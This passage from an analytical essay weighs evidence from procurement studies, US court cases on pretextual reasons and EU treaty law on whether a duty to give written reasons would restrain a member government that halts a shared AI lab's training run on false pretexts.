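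*Do the Right Thing* describes a comparable experiment in which professionals from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to favour information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, and did not always lead them to rely on the most accurate information. M's ministers would answer to the other members, but also to their own cabinet and voters, who might want the halt for the company's sake.

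### From a participant to a government

In Xiao's game, a player who lied about an equal division gained $3, while M's company might gain a large share of a market. The size of the gain makes no difference in Xiao's formula, which assumes that the discomfort of violating the reader's expectations grows in proportion to the money. A person who would be honest over $3 would then be honest over $3 billion. The experiment did not test this assumption. If discomfort grows more slowly than the gain, a large enough prize will overcome it.

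The participants in these experiments also faced the temptation, made the decision and wrote the explanation themselves, unless the experimenter separated the tasks, as Liu did. In a government, different people do these things. A minister who wants to protect a company may never read a draft, and the engineer who writes the risk rationale may know nothing about the company. She could write a detailed, sincere justification for a pretextual halt. Neither would feel much of the discomfort that Xiao thinks keeps people honest.

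Other differences would put more pressure on M than on the participants. Xiao removed reputation and punishment from the game, whereas M would have a reputation with its partners to protect. Stiglitz's finding about review is the most useful for the founders, because review can restrain an organisation even if nobody in it feels uncomfortable about lying, provided the reviewer can check the relevant facts.

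## Do officials and professionals act differently when a written reason becomes compulsory?

Experiments on individuals cannot show whether a duty to give reasons restrains an organisation. Testing that requires a real agency that had to start giving reasons for some decisions but not others. Such cases are rare. Stiglitz points out that courts and agencies explain almost all their important decisions, and that those they leave unexplained, such as rulings on evidence during a trial, tend to be minor. Comparing the two groups would mostly show that important decisions differ from unimportant ones.

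*Empty Reasons?* studies how American contracting officials responded when Congress required them to give reasons on large contracts in one programme but not on smaller ones, which serve as a comparison.

### A new duty for contracts above $20 million

American agencies normally have to invite competing bids for their contracts. Under a 1984 law, an agency that wants to award a contract without competition, known as a sole-source award, must justify the choice in writing, have a third party approve the justification, and publish it. Stiglitz reproduces part of a roughly five-page justification for extending an office lease at John F. Kennedy airport in New York by three years.

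Until 2011 this duty did not cover the 8(a) programme, which the Small Business Administration runs for small firms owned by socially and economically disadvantaged people and groups. The programme accounts for 2% to 3% of federal contract spending. Most 8(a) firms have to compete for contracts above $4 million, or $6.5 million in manufacturing. Firms owned by Alaska Native Corporations and Indian tribes could receive sole-source contracts of any size without a word of explanation, and so could Native Hawaiian firms in defence contracting. ("Tribal firms" will cover all of these.)

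The programme's payments to firms owned by Alaska Native Corporations grew from $265 million in 2000 to $3.9 billion in 2008, and Congress became concerned about poor oversight of large awards. It therefore removed the exemption from written justification for sole-source 8(a) awards worth more than $20 million, but kept it for smaller ones. From 16 March 2011, officials who wanted to make one of the larger awards had to describe what the agency needed, cite the law that let them skip competition, and state that the price was fair and the award was in the agency's best interest. A senior official had to approve the document, and the agency had to publish it.

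The rules on when an agency could skip competition did not change, so officials could still make any award that had been lawful the year before, provided they explained it. M would be in a similar position under a reasons duty. Both duties are also one-sided, because an official who opened a contract to competition did not have to explain that choice, and a member that let a training run continue would not have to either.

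### Comparing large contracts with small ones

Budgets and attitudes to competition were also changing around March 2011, so comparing large contracts before and after that date would not isolate the effect of the rule. Stiglitz therefore used a difference-in-differences design. He measured the change in the share of large contracts open to competition, then subtracted the change among smaller contracts, which needed no justification. In an invented example, the competed share rises from 60% to 90% among large contracts and from 55% to 60% among small ones. The change among small contracts suggests that 5 points of the 30-point rise would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the rule is 25 points.

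With data on individual contracts, the same calculation becomes a regression:

competed = α + β₁ · after + β₂ · large + ρ · (after × large) + controls + error

*Competed*, *after* and *large* each equal 1 if the description fits the contract and 0 otherwise. β₁ is the change that large and small contracts shared, and β₂ is the difference that already existed between them. ρ is the extra change among large contracts once the rule applied. This is the rule's effect, which Stiglitz wanted to estimate, only if large and small contracts would have followed parallel trends without the rule.

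In his 2021 working paper, Stiglitz used up to 2,461 new contracts that agencies signed between January 2007 and September 2015. The estimated effect was 25 percentage points without controls, 35 when he allowed for differences between years and between agencies, and 31 when he also added details about the firms and the places of work. The estimate of 35 has a standard error of 10 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 55 points. When he tested an imaginary rule that began a year early, he found no significant effect, which supports the assumption of parallel trends.

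The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found errors in the same contract database in *Federal Contracting* (2012). An Army contract worth about $84 million was recorded as $24 million, and a pair worth $350 million was recorded as zero. The report also found that one naval command had begun to require justifications for all sole-source 8(a) awards above $4 million, so some of the small contracts were not exempt in practice. Problems like these make the distinction between large and small contracts less clear, and are more likely to hide an effect than to create one.

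### Keeping a contract under the limit

The working paper also used a discontinuity design, comparing contracts just above $20 million with contracts just below. If nothing else changes at $20 million, a jump in competition there must come from the rule. Stiglitz found a jump of about 50 points after March 2011 and no clear jump before.

This method fails if officials can choose which side of the limit a contract falls on. An official with a weak case for a $21 million award can trim it to $19.9 million. That moves a doubtful sole-source award from just above the limit to just below it, which exaggerates the jump. The working paper's tests did not detect a significant problem after the reform, but in the 2025 article Stiglitz reports that sophisticated entities sorted themselves around the limit. The article relies on the difference-in-differences design instead, so the working paper's estimate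 of 31 to 35 points is a better guide than its estimate of 50. Stiglitz takes the sorting as further evidence that the duty mattered, since people would have little reason to avoid an empty formality.

GAO found some likely instances. Officials at one Army Corps of Engineers office misread a memo about the coming rule and treated $20 million as a cap. In August and September 2011 they awarded four sole-source contracts, each with a ceiling of exactly $20 million instead of their usual $15 million. According to GAO's *DOD Small Business Contracting* (2016), the Marine Corps had once bought training exercises through a five-year sole-source contract worth $319 million. It later gave the same firm two one-year contracts within six months, each for slightly under $10 million. The Marines needed much less training by then, so this may not have been evasion. The official in charge did not know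 why his predecessor had split the work.

Contracts could also start small and grow. Stiglitz found signs of weaker compliance when a later modification pushed a contract over $20 million.

A member of a shared lab could exploit a time threshold in the same way. If the treaty required a risk rationale only for halts longer than two weeks, M could halt for thirteen days, resume for one, and halt again. Founders who wanted a lighter duty for short halts would have to apply the threshold to the combined length of a member's halts.

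Avoidance also complicates the difference-in-differences estimate. Stiglitz left out contracts within $1 million of the limit and got almost the same results, but that does not account for a $30 million project that officials cut to $17 million or split in two. Avoidance can raise the competed share even if officials open no more contracts to bids. Suppose an agency awards 100 large contracts, 60 of them with competition. If 30 of the other 40 shrink, split or disappear, 60 of the remaining 70 are competed, and the share rises from 60% to 86%.

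This does seem to explain part of the effect. After the rule, the number of large contracts fell by more than half relative to the number of small ones. But officials also held more competitions. GAO's figures imply that the Defense Department competed about 130 8(a) contracts above $20 million in fiscal year 2011 and about 150 in 2015.

### The forecast that the duty would only cause delay

In *Assessing the Impact of Requiring Justification and Approval Review*, Moore, Cox and colleagues (2012) at the American research organisation RAND predicted that the rule might delay large sole-source awards but would have little effect on their number. They finished their research in May 2011, before the rule had had time to show any effect.

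They argued, sensibly, that having to write a justification would deter hardly anyone. Contracting staff had said they made large sole-source awards mainly because the people who needed the goods or services were in a hurry. Such an award could take as little as two months, and a justification might stretch that to four, but a competition could take four times as long as a sole-source award. An official with an urgent request would therefore put up with the paperwork because, in Stephenson's terms, the burden was smaller than the value of the award.

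Representatives of the tribal firms were more pessimistic, and closer to the truth. They complained at hearings that the pending requirement was already acting as a cap and discouraging officials.

The Defense Department made 163 sole-source 8(a) awards above $20 million in the five fiscal years to 2010 and 22 in the next five, by GAO's count. Such awards fell quickly across the government, from 42 in the eleven months or so before the rule requiring written reasons took effect to 14 in the following year, although some officials may have hurried contracts through before the deadline.

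The forecast of little change in numbers was therefore wrong, unless something other than the rule caused the drop. Defence officials suggested several other causes to GAO, and most cited a new emphasis on competition throughout the department. Officials at almost half of the 14 offices that GAO contacted said that budgets or needs had shrunk, leaving most of their contracts below $20 million. Others said they had previously been too busy to run competitions. At one office, the annual value of contracts had grown from $200 million to $1.2 billion over a decade with no increase in staff, and sole-source awards were the quickest way to handle the work.

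The difference-in-differences design removes these influences as long as they affected large and small contracts alike, but it cannot remove pressure that fell only on large ones. In January 2011, two months before the rule took effect, the Army's procurement chiefs sent out a memo that mentioned the coming duty and told staff to limit sole-source 8(a) awards above $20 million. An Army official who then put a large contract out to bid might have been avoiding the paperwork or obeying the memo. One could fairly count the memo as part of the rule's effect, because the new duty helped to prompt it, but an order from above influences officials differently from having to write a reason.

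### The document and the signature

The justification does not seem to have been hard to write. The federal rules required less than for an ordinary sole-source justification, because officials did not have to describe their market research, list other interested firms or certify that the document was accurate. A few defence officials told GAO that the justification was "not that hard to write" but still deterred them, because other people had to be willing to review and sign it, which could slow the contract down. For awards this large, the head of the contracting organisation or the agency's most senior procurement official generally had to sign. Other officials said they would still make a sole-source award if they found that only one firm could do the work.

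Officials also failed to follow the rule for most awards in the first year. Only three of the 14 awards came with the required justification. In five cases officials did not know about the duty, and in four they wrote the wrong kind of justification. The Drug Enforcement Administration decided that it did not need a justification for a $448 million contract because it had started the process before the rule took effect. Officials at the Interior Department were unsure whether the rule applied to their contract and wrote nothing. The Small Business Administration was supposed to reject large awards that lacked a justification, but GAO found that it had no procedure for checking.

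The rule could have caused the drop in awards even though so few officials followed it, because the 14 cases are a skewed sample. Officials who knew about the duty and disliked it could avoid it by holding a competition, and would then not appear among the 14. Those who went ahead would include an unusual number who had never heard of it.

Compliance later improved. Government Executive's *Pentagon's Sole-Source Contracts Continue to Dwindle, Says GAO* (2014) reported that by September 2014 the auditors found the Defense Department was properly justifying most such awards. Yet in fiscal year 2015, a $24 million Marine Corps contract for vehicle repairs passed several levels of review, including by lawyers, before anyone noticed that it had no written justification.

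Stiglitz's estimate therefore measures the combined effect of requiring officials to write reasons, get a superior's signature, wait longer and publish the result. No group of officials had to write reasons without also seeking approval, so his data cannot separate the effects of writing and approval. His laboratory participants responded more to a reasons duty when they expected a review, and the comments to GAO suggest the same. The signature probably had a larger effect than the writing, although nobody has measured the two separately.

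### What happened when the duty went away

In October 2015 the government raised the limit to $22 million to account for inflation. In March 2020 the Defense Department raised its own limit to $100 million, which exempted many contracts from the requirement for written reasons. If officials had come to prefer competition for its own sake, as many had told GAO, the 2020 change should have had little effect on how often they used it.

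GAO's *DOD Small Business Contracting* (2022) counted 159 sole-source awards above $22 million in fiscal years 2016 to 2021. Officials made 54 of them in the four and a half years before the threshold for a written justification rose from $22 million to $100 million, and 105 in the eighteen months after, an increase from about one a month to nearly six. The average award also grew, from about $24 million in 2016, just over the old threshold, to about $52 million in 2021. No award after the change exceeded $100 million, above which officials would still have needed a justification, but none had in the years just before the change either.

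These figures are less reliable than Stiglitz's estimate because GAO did not compare them with a control group. Sole-source awards had been growing since 2016, when there were only six, and the new limit came in at the start of the pandemic, when many purchases were urgent. Civilian agencies kept the limit of $22 million until October 2020 and then raised it only to $25 million, so a comparison with their awards would show how much of the rise was due to the change. Still, the timing suggests that officials did not develop a lasting habit of competition during the nine years they had to justify large awards. If so, founders of a shared lab can't count on a reasons duty to keep its effect after they relax it, even if members have got used to it.

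### Who could still get a contract

The rule changed which firms won large contracts. Relative to small contracts, the share of large contracts going to tribal firms fell by about 35 percentage points, and the share going to firms with addresses in or near Washington rose by about 21. Stiglitz suggests that the Washington firms had easier access to lawyers and other people skilled in procedure. He also allows that tribal firms may have held a disproportionate share of the contracts that nobody could justify.

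Any rule that discouraged large sole-source awards was bound to hurt tribal firms most, since they were the main firms entitled to receive them. The agencies had to produce the justifications, so the Washington firms may have gained because they were better at writing bids. Tribal firms adapted to competition at least in the Defense Department, where they won 26 competed 8(a) contracts above $20 million in 2011 and 48, almost a third of the total, in 2015.

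Requiring written reasons could also shift power inside a shared lab. If small members could not prepare a case in time, halts would come mostly from members with large AI industries, which are also the most likely to have a company that would profit from a delay.

The procurement evidence can't show whether the duty stopped the right decisions. Some of the contracts that disappeared may have been favours that officials didn't want to defend in public, and others may have been worthwhile awards that officials gave up because of the extra work. Stiglitz says his analysis can't tell these apart. He measured whether officials held competitions, the main aim of the law, but did not test whether their published justifications were true. An official who wanted to reward a friend's firm and wrote a plausible account of the agency's needs would look the same in his data as an honest one.

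### From a contracting officer to a government

A contracting officer who skipped competition mostly saved time. An officer who found the paperwork too much trouble could hold a competition and get the goods later. M has no such alternative, because its company loses the four months altogether if M lets the run continue. The duty to give written reasons should therefore restrain a determined member much less than it restrained the officials.

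The officer also had a superior who could refuse to sign. Nobody outside M's government could have that power without ending M's right to halt alone. The founders could instead require a named minister, or the head of government, to sign each risk rationale. An industry ministry that wanted a delay would then have to persuade someone more senior to sign a claim about danger. This would help against a pretext that starts in one part of a government, but not against one that the head of government shares.

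The timing of the signature also matters. Officials needed their signature before making an award, when a refusal would still have done the agency little harm. If M files its reasons after an emergency halt, few ministers would refuse to sign, because that would mean reversing a public act.

The table shows the procurement results alongside two of the experiments described earlier. The entries in the last column can't be ranked against each other because each study measured something different.

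| Who had to explain or answer for a decision | Who checked or read it | What followed a bad or missing reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials making sole-source 8(a) awards above $20 million, 2011 to 2015 (Stiglitz) | A senior official, then the public | The approver could refuse, and the award could not lawfully go ahead | Share of large contracts competed rose by 31 to 35 points in the fuller models |
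| The same officials in the rule's first year (GAO) | The Small Business Administration was meant to check, but had no procedure | Awards went ahead | 11 of 14 awards lacked the right justification |
| Defence officials making awards of $22 million to $100 million after March 2020 (GAO) | Nobody, as the duty no longer applied | Nothing | Awards rose from about one a month to nearly six |
| Players reporting how a computer had divided money (Xiao) | A stranger who knew the truth | Nothing | Lying fell significantly in one of six comparisons |
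| Chinese judges who expected students to discuss their decisions (Liu) | Law students, who would not know the judges' names | Nothing | No detectable difference |

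## How do American courts handle thin, shifting and false reasons?

The contracting officials in Stiglitz's study had to justify their decisions to a superior in their own agency, but American agencies often have to satisfy a court as well. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) requires judges to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the Supreme Court has developed a body of law from those words on what counts as a good enough reason.

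### Holding an agency to its own reasons

The oldest rule is that a court reviewing an agency's decision considers only the grounds on which the agency acted. It comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was supervising its reorganisation. The SEC refused to let them convert those shares into stock in the new company because it believed that judges had long forbidden such purchases. The Supreme Court found that judges had not. The SEC's lawyers offered better grounds, but the Court would not consider them and sent the case back.

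The SEC then reissued the order, this time citing its own experience and the policy of the statute. The Court upheld it in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, pointed out that the order, the evidence and the legislation had not changed.

If a shared lab adopted the *Chenery* rule and M's filing said only "unacceptable safety risks", M could not justify the filing at the hearing with an expert's argument that its ministers had never considered. But M could withdraw the filing and halt again for the expert's reasons.

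*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) set the standard reasons must meet. In 1981 the federal road-safety agency withdrew a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It argued that manufacturers would mostly fit belts that passengers could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Court required a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made" and found none. The agency had not explained why, if detachable belts were the problem, it didn't require airbags. In this case, having to explain the decision led to a different one in 1984, when the Transportation Department ordered manufacturers to phase in airbags or automatic belts unless enough states passed seat-belt laws.

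A reviewer could question M in the same way. If M says the laboratory's security cannot contain the model, the reviewer could ask why M did not propose moving the model to isolated machines while training continued.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to consider reasons that the department had added after making its decision. In 2017 the department ended DACA, a programme that protected about 700,000 people who had come to the country illegally as children. The acting secretary, Elaine Duke, gave one main reason, that the programme was unlawful. After a judge found her explanation too thin, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, added several policy reasons, nine months after the decision. The Court said the department could elaborate on Duke's original reasons or make a new decision for whatever reasons it liked. Justice Brett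 Kavanaugh objected that the ban on post hoc reasons should apply to lawyers' arguments in court, not to an explanation from the head of the department.

Everyone in the case agreed that the government had the power to end DACA, so the ruling imposed only a delay. A new president took office in January 2021, before the department had completed a second attempt, and kept the programme.

In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Court accepted a fresh decision to end a policy of making asylum seekers wait in Mexico. After losing in a lower court, the department had reconsidered and reached the same result with a fuller explanation. It had clearly preferred that result from the start, but the Court did not treat a prior preference as proof of bad faith.

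### An adequate reason that was not the real one

None of these rules would stop filing (c), M's detailed pretext. The U.S. Supreme Court has come closest to catching such a filing in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019).

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced in 2018 that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. He overruled the unanimous advice of the Census Bureau's experts, according to Northwest Public Broadcasting's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*. Five Supreme Court justices still held that a reasonable secretary could have weighed the evidence as he did.

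The problem was how Ross had arrived at his reason. Three months after the decision, he filed a memo admitting that he had begun considering the question soon after his appointment, well before the Justice Department asked for it. A judge then ordered the government to hand over more documents, and the more than 12,000 pages it added to the record showed that Ross had wanted the question from the start. His staff had looked for a department willing to request it, but the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security had both declined. Ross then personally approached the attorney general, and the Justice Department sent the request that Ross later cited. The Justice Department also refused to meet the Census Bureau's experts to discuss a better source of data.

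Chief Justice John Roberts and the four liberal justices concluded that the explanation was contrived, and the Court sent the decision back. The mismatch between Ross's explanation and the evidence of how he had decided was enough, so they did not have to establish his real reason. EU law has a broadly similar ground of annulment, misuse of powers. M's partners might be able to show that M chose its reason after its decision, even if they never found out about the company.

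Courts rarely find pretext because challengers usually can't get the evidence. Courts normally review only the file the agency compiled, and a challenger who wants more must first make a strong showing of bad faith. In the census case, Ross's own memo supplied much of that showing. The Court also said that an agency may have unstated reasons alongside its stated one, and that political priorities alone do not make a decision unlawful. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back*, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that this was the first time the Court had rejected an otherwise adequate rationale solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. He feared that opponents of every future administration would make the same accusation.

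The government could have tried again with an honest reason. But the census forms had to go to the printers that summer, and the administration dropped the question in July 2019.

### Three versions of a travel ban

A year before the census ruling, Roberts wrote the majority opinion in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). Donald Trump had called for a complete shutdown of Muslims entering the United States when he was a candidate, and after taking office he restricted travel from a group of mostly Muslim countries three times in eight months, citing national security.

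| Date of order | Countries | Duration | Support offered | In court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 7 | 90 days | A list from an earlier visa law, with little about each country | Judges blocked it within days, and the president replaced it |
| March 2017 | 6 | 90 days | A short account of conditions in each country | Judges blocked it, but the Supreme Court let part of it take effect |
| September 2017 | 8 | No end date | A worldwide review of how well governments shared information about travellers | The Supreme Court upheld it, 5–4 |

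The majority was impressed that the third order was 12 pages long and described the review behind it, giving more detail than any earlier president had under the same law. The challengers objected that the report from the review was apparently only 17 pages long. Roberts answered that a report's length is little guide to its substance, so he would not have drawn the inference from effort that Stephenson's signalling theory supports. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the government had merely repackaged a ban on Muslims.

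Early defeats in court changed the policy as well as the paperwork. The second order exempted permanent residents and people who already held visas, and dropped Iraq. The third allowed officials to grant individual waivers, but it kept five of the original seven countries on the list and replaced the 90-day pause with a restriction that had no end date.

The Court never decided whether security was the president's true reason. It considered his statements about Muslims but asked only whether the policy could plausibly serve its stated purpose. The published record fits two accounts. Either the first order was a pretext, which the courts narrowed somewhat and taught the government to document properly, or the president sincerely feared terrorism and the courts made him produce the evidence he should have had at the start. The first account is more likely because the ban came before the worldwide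 review.

M would have the same opportunity to improve its case, because a reviewer who returned a filing and explained its weaknesses would be telling M what to write next time.

### Stopping construction for national security

The nearest domestic parallel to M's halt involves wind farms. On 22 August 2025, the Interior Department's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management ordered construction to stop on Revolution Wind, a $5 billion project of 65 turbines off Rhode Island that was about 80% complete. The bureau cited "the protection of national security interests of the United States" and possible interference with other uses of the sea. It gave no findings about the project, so its order closely resembled M's filing (a).

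Judge Royce Lamberth blocked the order a month later. He called the halt "the height of arbitrary and capricious actions" and noted that the bureau had no factual findings connecting Revolution Wind to either concern, Ocean State Media reported. A White House spokesperson responded that the ruling would not be the final say, according to Bloomberg Government's *Orsted Venture Wins Court Ruling to Restart Wind Farm Work*.

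Construction resumed, but on 22 December, three months after the ruling, the bureau issued another order. It suspended Revolution Wind and four other projects for 90 days "for reasons of national security", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Revolution Wind May Proceed with Its Offshore Wind Energy Project* (2026). Troutman Pepper Locke's *Five for Five* reports that this time the bureau relied on an "additional assessment" from the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. The assessment referred to "the rapid evolution of relevant adversary technologies". It was classified, but the Interior Department said publicly that turbines interfere with radar.

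The better-supported order did no better in court. By 2 February 2026 all five projects had won preliminary injunctions that let the developers resume work, according to Jones Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in U.S. Courts* (2026). Lamberth, who again heard the Revolution Wind case, said the government had not explained why the new information required stopping construction. E&E News' *Revolution Wind beats Trump in court, raising hope for other frozen projects* reported that he thought the work should continue while officials considered how to deal with any new danger.

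Lamberth also considered whether officials had acted as if they were alarmed. The Bond Buyer's *A court overrules Trump's halt on Connecticut wind farm again* notes that the Interior Department had held the classified report for a month before acting. The developer's lawyer told the court that officials had met the company routinely during that month without mentioning any concern. Lamberth cited this timeline in saying he was not persuaded there was an emergency, according to The New Bedford Light's *Federal judge allows Revolution Wind to resume construction off R.I. coast*. Three days before the hearing, Trump had told oil executives that his goal was "to not let any windmill be built". E&E News' *Judge reverses Trump order halting Revolution Wind* reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had also heightened Lamberth's concerns by criticising offshore wind in December on grounds unrelated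 to security.

Preliminary injunctions rest on a judge's view of who is likely to win, so these rulings do not establish that the security concern was false. But they show how a reviewer with no expertise in radar can test an urgent claim. A shared lab's reviewer could ask when M first saw the alarming result, whom it told, and what it did in the meantime.

Revolution Wind still lost 31 days to the first order and 21 to the second, and the last of the five projects to win an injunction had been idle for 42 days. In that case, Lamberth found that the project would suffer irreparable harm if it stayed idle for the full 90 days, and JURIST's *US judge allows wind-power project off New York coast to progress* (2026) quotes him on the loss of specialised vessels. If a reviewer acted as quickly as these judges, M might get three to six weeks of the four months it wants, and could then file a second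 rationale and start again.

### One written finding before two courts

The wind-farm orders gave few reasons, but the governing rules left the bureau some freedom in how to explain itself. A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic in 2026 involved a statute that specifies what the written decision must contain.

Anthropic's contracts barred the Department of War from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and the company refused to drop those limits. On 27 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems. The statute he invoked, Section 3252 of the armed-forces code, required him first to determine in writing that the exclusion was necessary and that "less intrusive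 measures" were not reasonably available. He also had to tell congressional committees which measures he had considered and why he had rejected them.

Judge Rita Lin examined that paperwork in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The record contained the finding about less intrusive measures, but Lin called the statements boilerplate because no document discussed any such measure. Hegseth's six identical notices to Congress also lacked the required discussion. Lin concluded that he had recited the legal test without applying it.

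Lin also found signs of pretext. The main justification was a four-page memo dated 2 March, one business day after the announcement. Its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic, although the department's rules assigned the risk assessment to its intelligence chief. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it. Michael's next declaration, a week after his first, dealt only with the risk from future updates. He had also emailed the company the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* to argue that an official may have a preferred outcome in advance. Lin answered that the department in that case had taken six weeks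 to reconsider.

The written determination was central to her ruling under the APA. She also held that the government had violated the Constitution by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism and by denying it a hearing.

Hegseth had made a second designation under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and challenges to it went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges upheld it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Hegseth had again found that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The majority accepted that he could make a "clean break" with Claude rather than slowly review every system that used it. It also found no retaliation, because the department had tolerated Anthropic's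 advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused its contract terms.

The statutes explain part of the difference. Section 3252 covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The other Act covers any person who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority read that to include building limits into a model for honest reasons. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the Act to require hostile or deceptive conduct. A shared lab's treaty that allowed a halt for any "risk" would likewise leave reviewers little to test.

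The courts also differed over skipped steps. Lin held that an omission is harmless only if it clearly made no difference, and that even a committed secretary might have changed his mind with better information. According to the account of Anthropic's rehearing petition in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority in Washington excused missing procedure because it would not have affected the decision. If that is accurate, the approach favours officials who have already made up their minds, because procedure is less likely to change their decisions. M's ministers in filing (c) would already have made up their minds.

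Because of the second designation, the government's loss in California did not end the exclusion. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes Michael saying that the company was still designated. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing.

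### What agencies do after they lose

Two studies examined how often an agency's defeat in court changes the outcome, which individual cases can't show. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott's *To the Chevron Station* (1990), a study of federal appeals, followed up cases that courts had sent back to agencies and found that the challengers eventually won major changes in about 40% of them. William Jordan's *Ossification Revisited* (2000) looked at rules that the appeals court in Washington had returned after hard-look review between 1985 and 1995, and found that the agency still carried out its policy in about 80% of those cases.

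The figures differ partly because the two studies counted different things, and an agency can make a major concession and still achieve most of what it wanted. Together, the studies suggest that agencies usually get their way in the end, but a substantial minority of challengers get something that matters to them. Neither study separated pretexts from honest mistakes. An agency that made an honest mistake may be more willing to change course, so challengers' success rate against pretexts could be lower.

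Whether a decision stays in force while the agency rewrites its reasons can matter more than who wins. American courts usually cancel a defective decision, but they sometimes return it to the agency and leave it in force. Lin noted that the appeals court in Washington had done this for a designation of the Chinese company Hesai, where it found only procedural errors. If reviewers treated M's halt that way, M could spend months improving its rationale while the chips stood idle. In the census and DACA cases, delay hurt the government, which was trying to change something before a deadline or an election, whereas M wants delay.

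Lamberth let construction continue while officials studied the danger. That suits a wind farm, because engineers may later be able to reduce its effect on radar. Continuing to train a model that might break out of the laboratory during the study would be reckless, so a shared lab would need a quicker decision on whether training could safely resume.

Counting cases after a defeat also misses the decisions that agencies never make because they expect to lose. Critics of hard-look review call this ossification, a complaint Thomas McGarity set out in a 1992 article. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, describes an example. After a series of defeats in court, the road-safety agency wrote fewer new safety standards and relied more on recalls, which were easier to defend.

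Jason and Susan Yackee tested the claim on much larger sets of rules. In a 2010 article, they found that federal agencies still issued many rules, and fairly quickly, and that extra procedures sometimes coincided with faster completion. In 2012, they examined the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990 and again found little sign of serious ossification. Richard Pierce replied that most of the department's rules were minor and uncontested, whereas McGarity's complaint was about large, disputed ones. Pierce's objection seems right, and a count of completed rules also leaves out those that officials never started.

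McGarity's warning is more relevant to M than the Yackees' averages, because a halt to frontier training would be large and disputed. But the agencies McGarity wrote about had to compile a record before they could act, which often took several years. If M could halt training first and file its reasons within days, the duty to give written reasons would discourage fewer sincere halts.

### Military and foreign affairs

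American law relaxes these demands where a shared lab would operate. The APA exempts any "military or foreign affairs function" from its rulemaking requirements, including public notice, comment and a statement of the rule's basis and purpose. The exemption does not by itself stop a court from reviewing a decision, but it removes much of the paperwork the court would review. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, data and technology across the border were a foreign affairs function. Courts need not accept such a broad reading, but an American order to halt a jointly owned laboratory would fit the exemption much more naturally.

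The president could also give the order himself. The Supreme Court has held that he is not an "agency", so the APA's standard would not apply to him directly, and judges would probably be at least as deferential as they were in *Trump v. Hawaii*. M's partners therefore could not rely on a member's own courts to examine its reasons. They would need the treaty to provide for a reviewer with power to demand documents and decide whether training resumes.

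## What does Article 296 TFEU demand, and does it restrain the EU institutions?

The founders of a shared lab would have to write any duty to give reasons into a treaty, and the European treaties have contained one since the 1950s. It is now in Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU): "Legal acts shall state the reasons on which they are based." The duty binds the bodies that the member states run together, including the Commission, which proposes laws, and the Council, where national ministers vote on them.

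### What counts as a sufficient reason

The treaty does not specify how detailed the reasons must be, so the Court of Justice developed a test. *Staff Matters* (2026), Union Syndicale's newsletter on EU employment law, sets out the test. The reasons must show clearly and unequivocally how the institution reached its decision, so that the people affected can understand it and the Court can review it. The detail required depends on the circumstances, including what the measure does and how much the people affected need an explanation.

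The duty to give reasons is a procedural requirement, separate from whether the reasons are correct. The Court can annul a sensible decision because the institution didn't explain it, or accept an explanation as complete and then annul the decision because the stated facts are wrong. M's generic filing (a) would probably fail the procedural requirement. With either detailed filing, the Court would go on to ask whether the test result was real and justified a halt.

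Neither step would expose a pretext based on true facts. EU law covers that under a separate ground of annulment called misuse of powers. A challenger must show, with objective, relevant and consistent evidence, that an institution acted solely or mainly for a purpose other than the one it stated, or to evade a procedure laid down in the treaties. If M halted training partly out of fear and partly to help its company, its partners would have to prove that helping the company was the main purpose.

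Challengers seldom prove that an institution's real purpose differed from its stated one. An official succeeded in *Giuffrida v Council* (1976), where the Court annulled an appointment because the Council had held the competition in order to give the post to someone already doing the job. But the Council had admitted its purpose, which M's ministers would not do.

### The Commission withdraws its own proposal

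The EU case most like M's halt began with emergency loans and grants for countries outside the Union that were running short of foreign currency. The European Parliament and the Council had to pass a separate law for each aid package, which took months. In July 2011 the Commission proposed a general regulation that would let it approve each payment itself, under the supervision of national officials.

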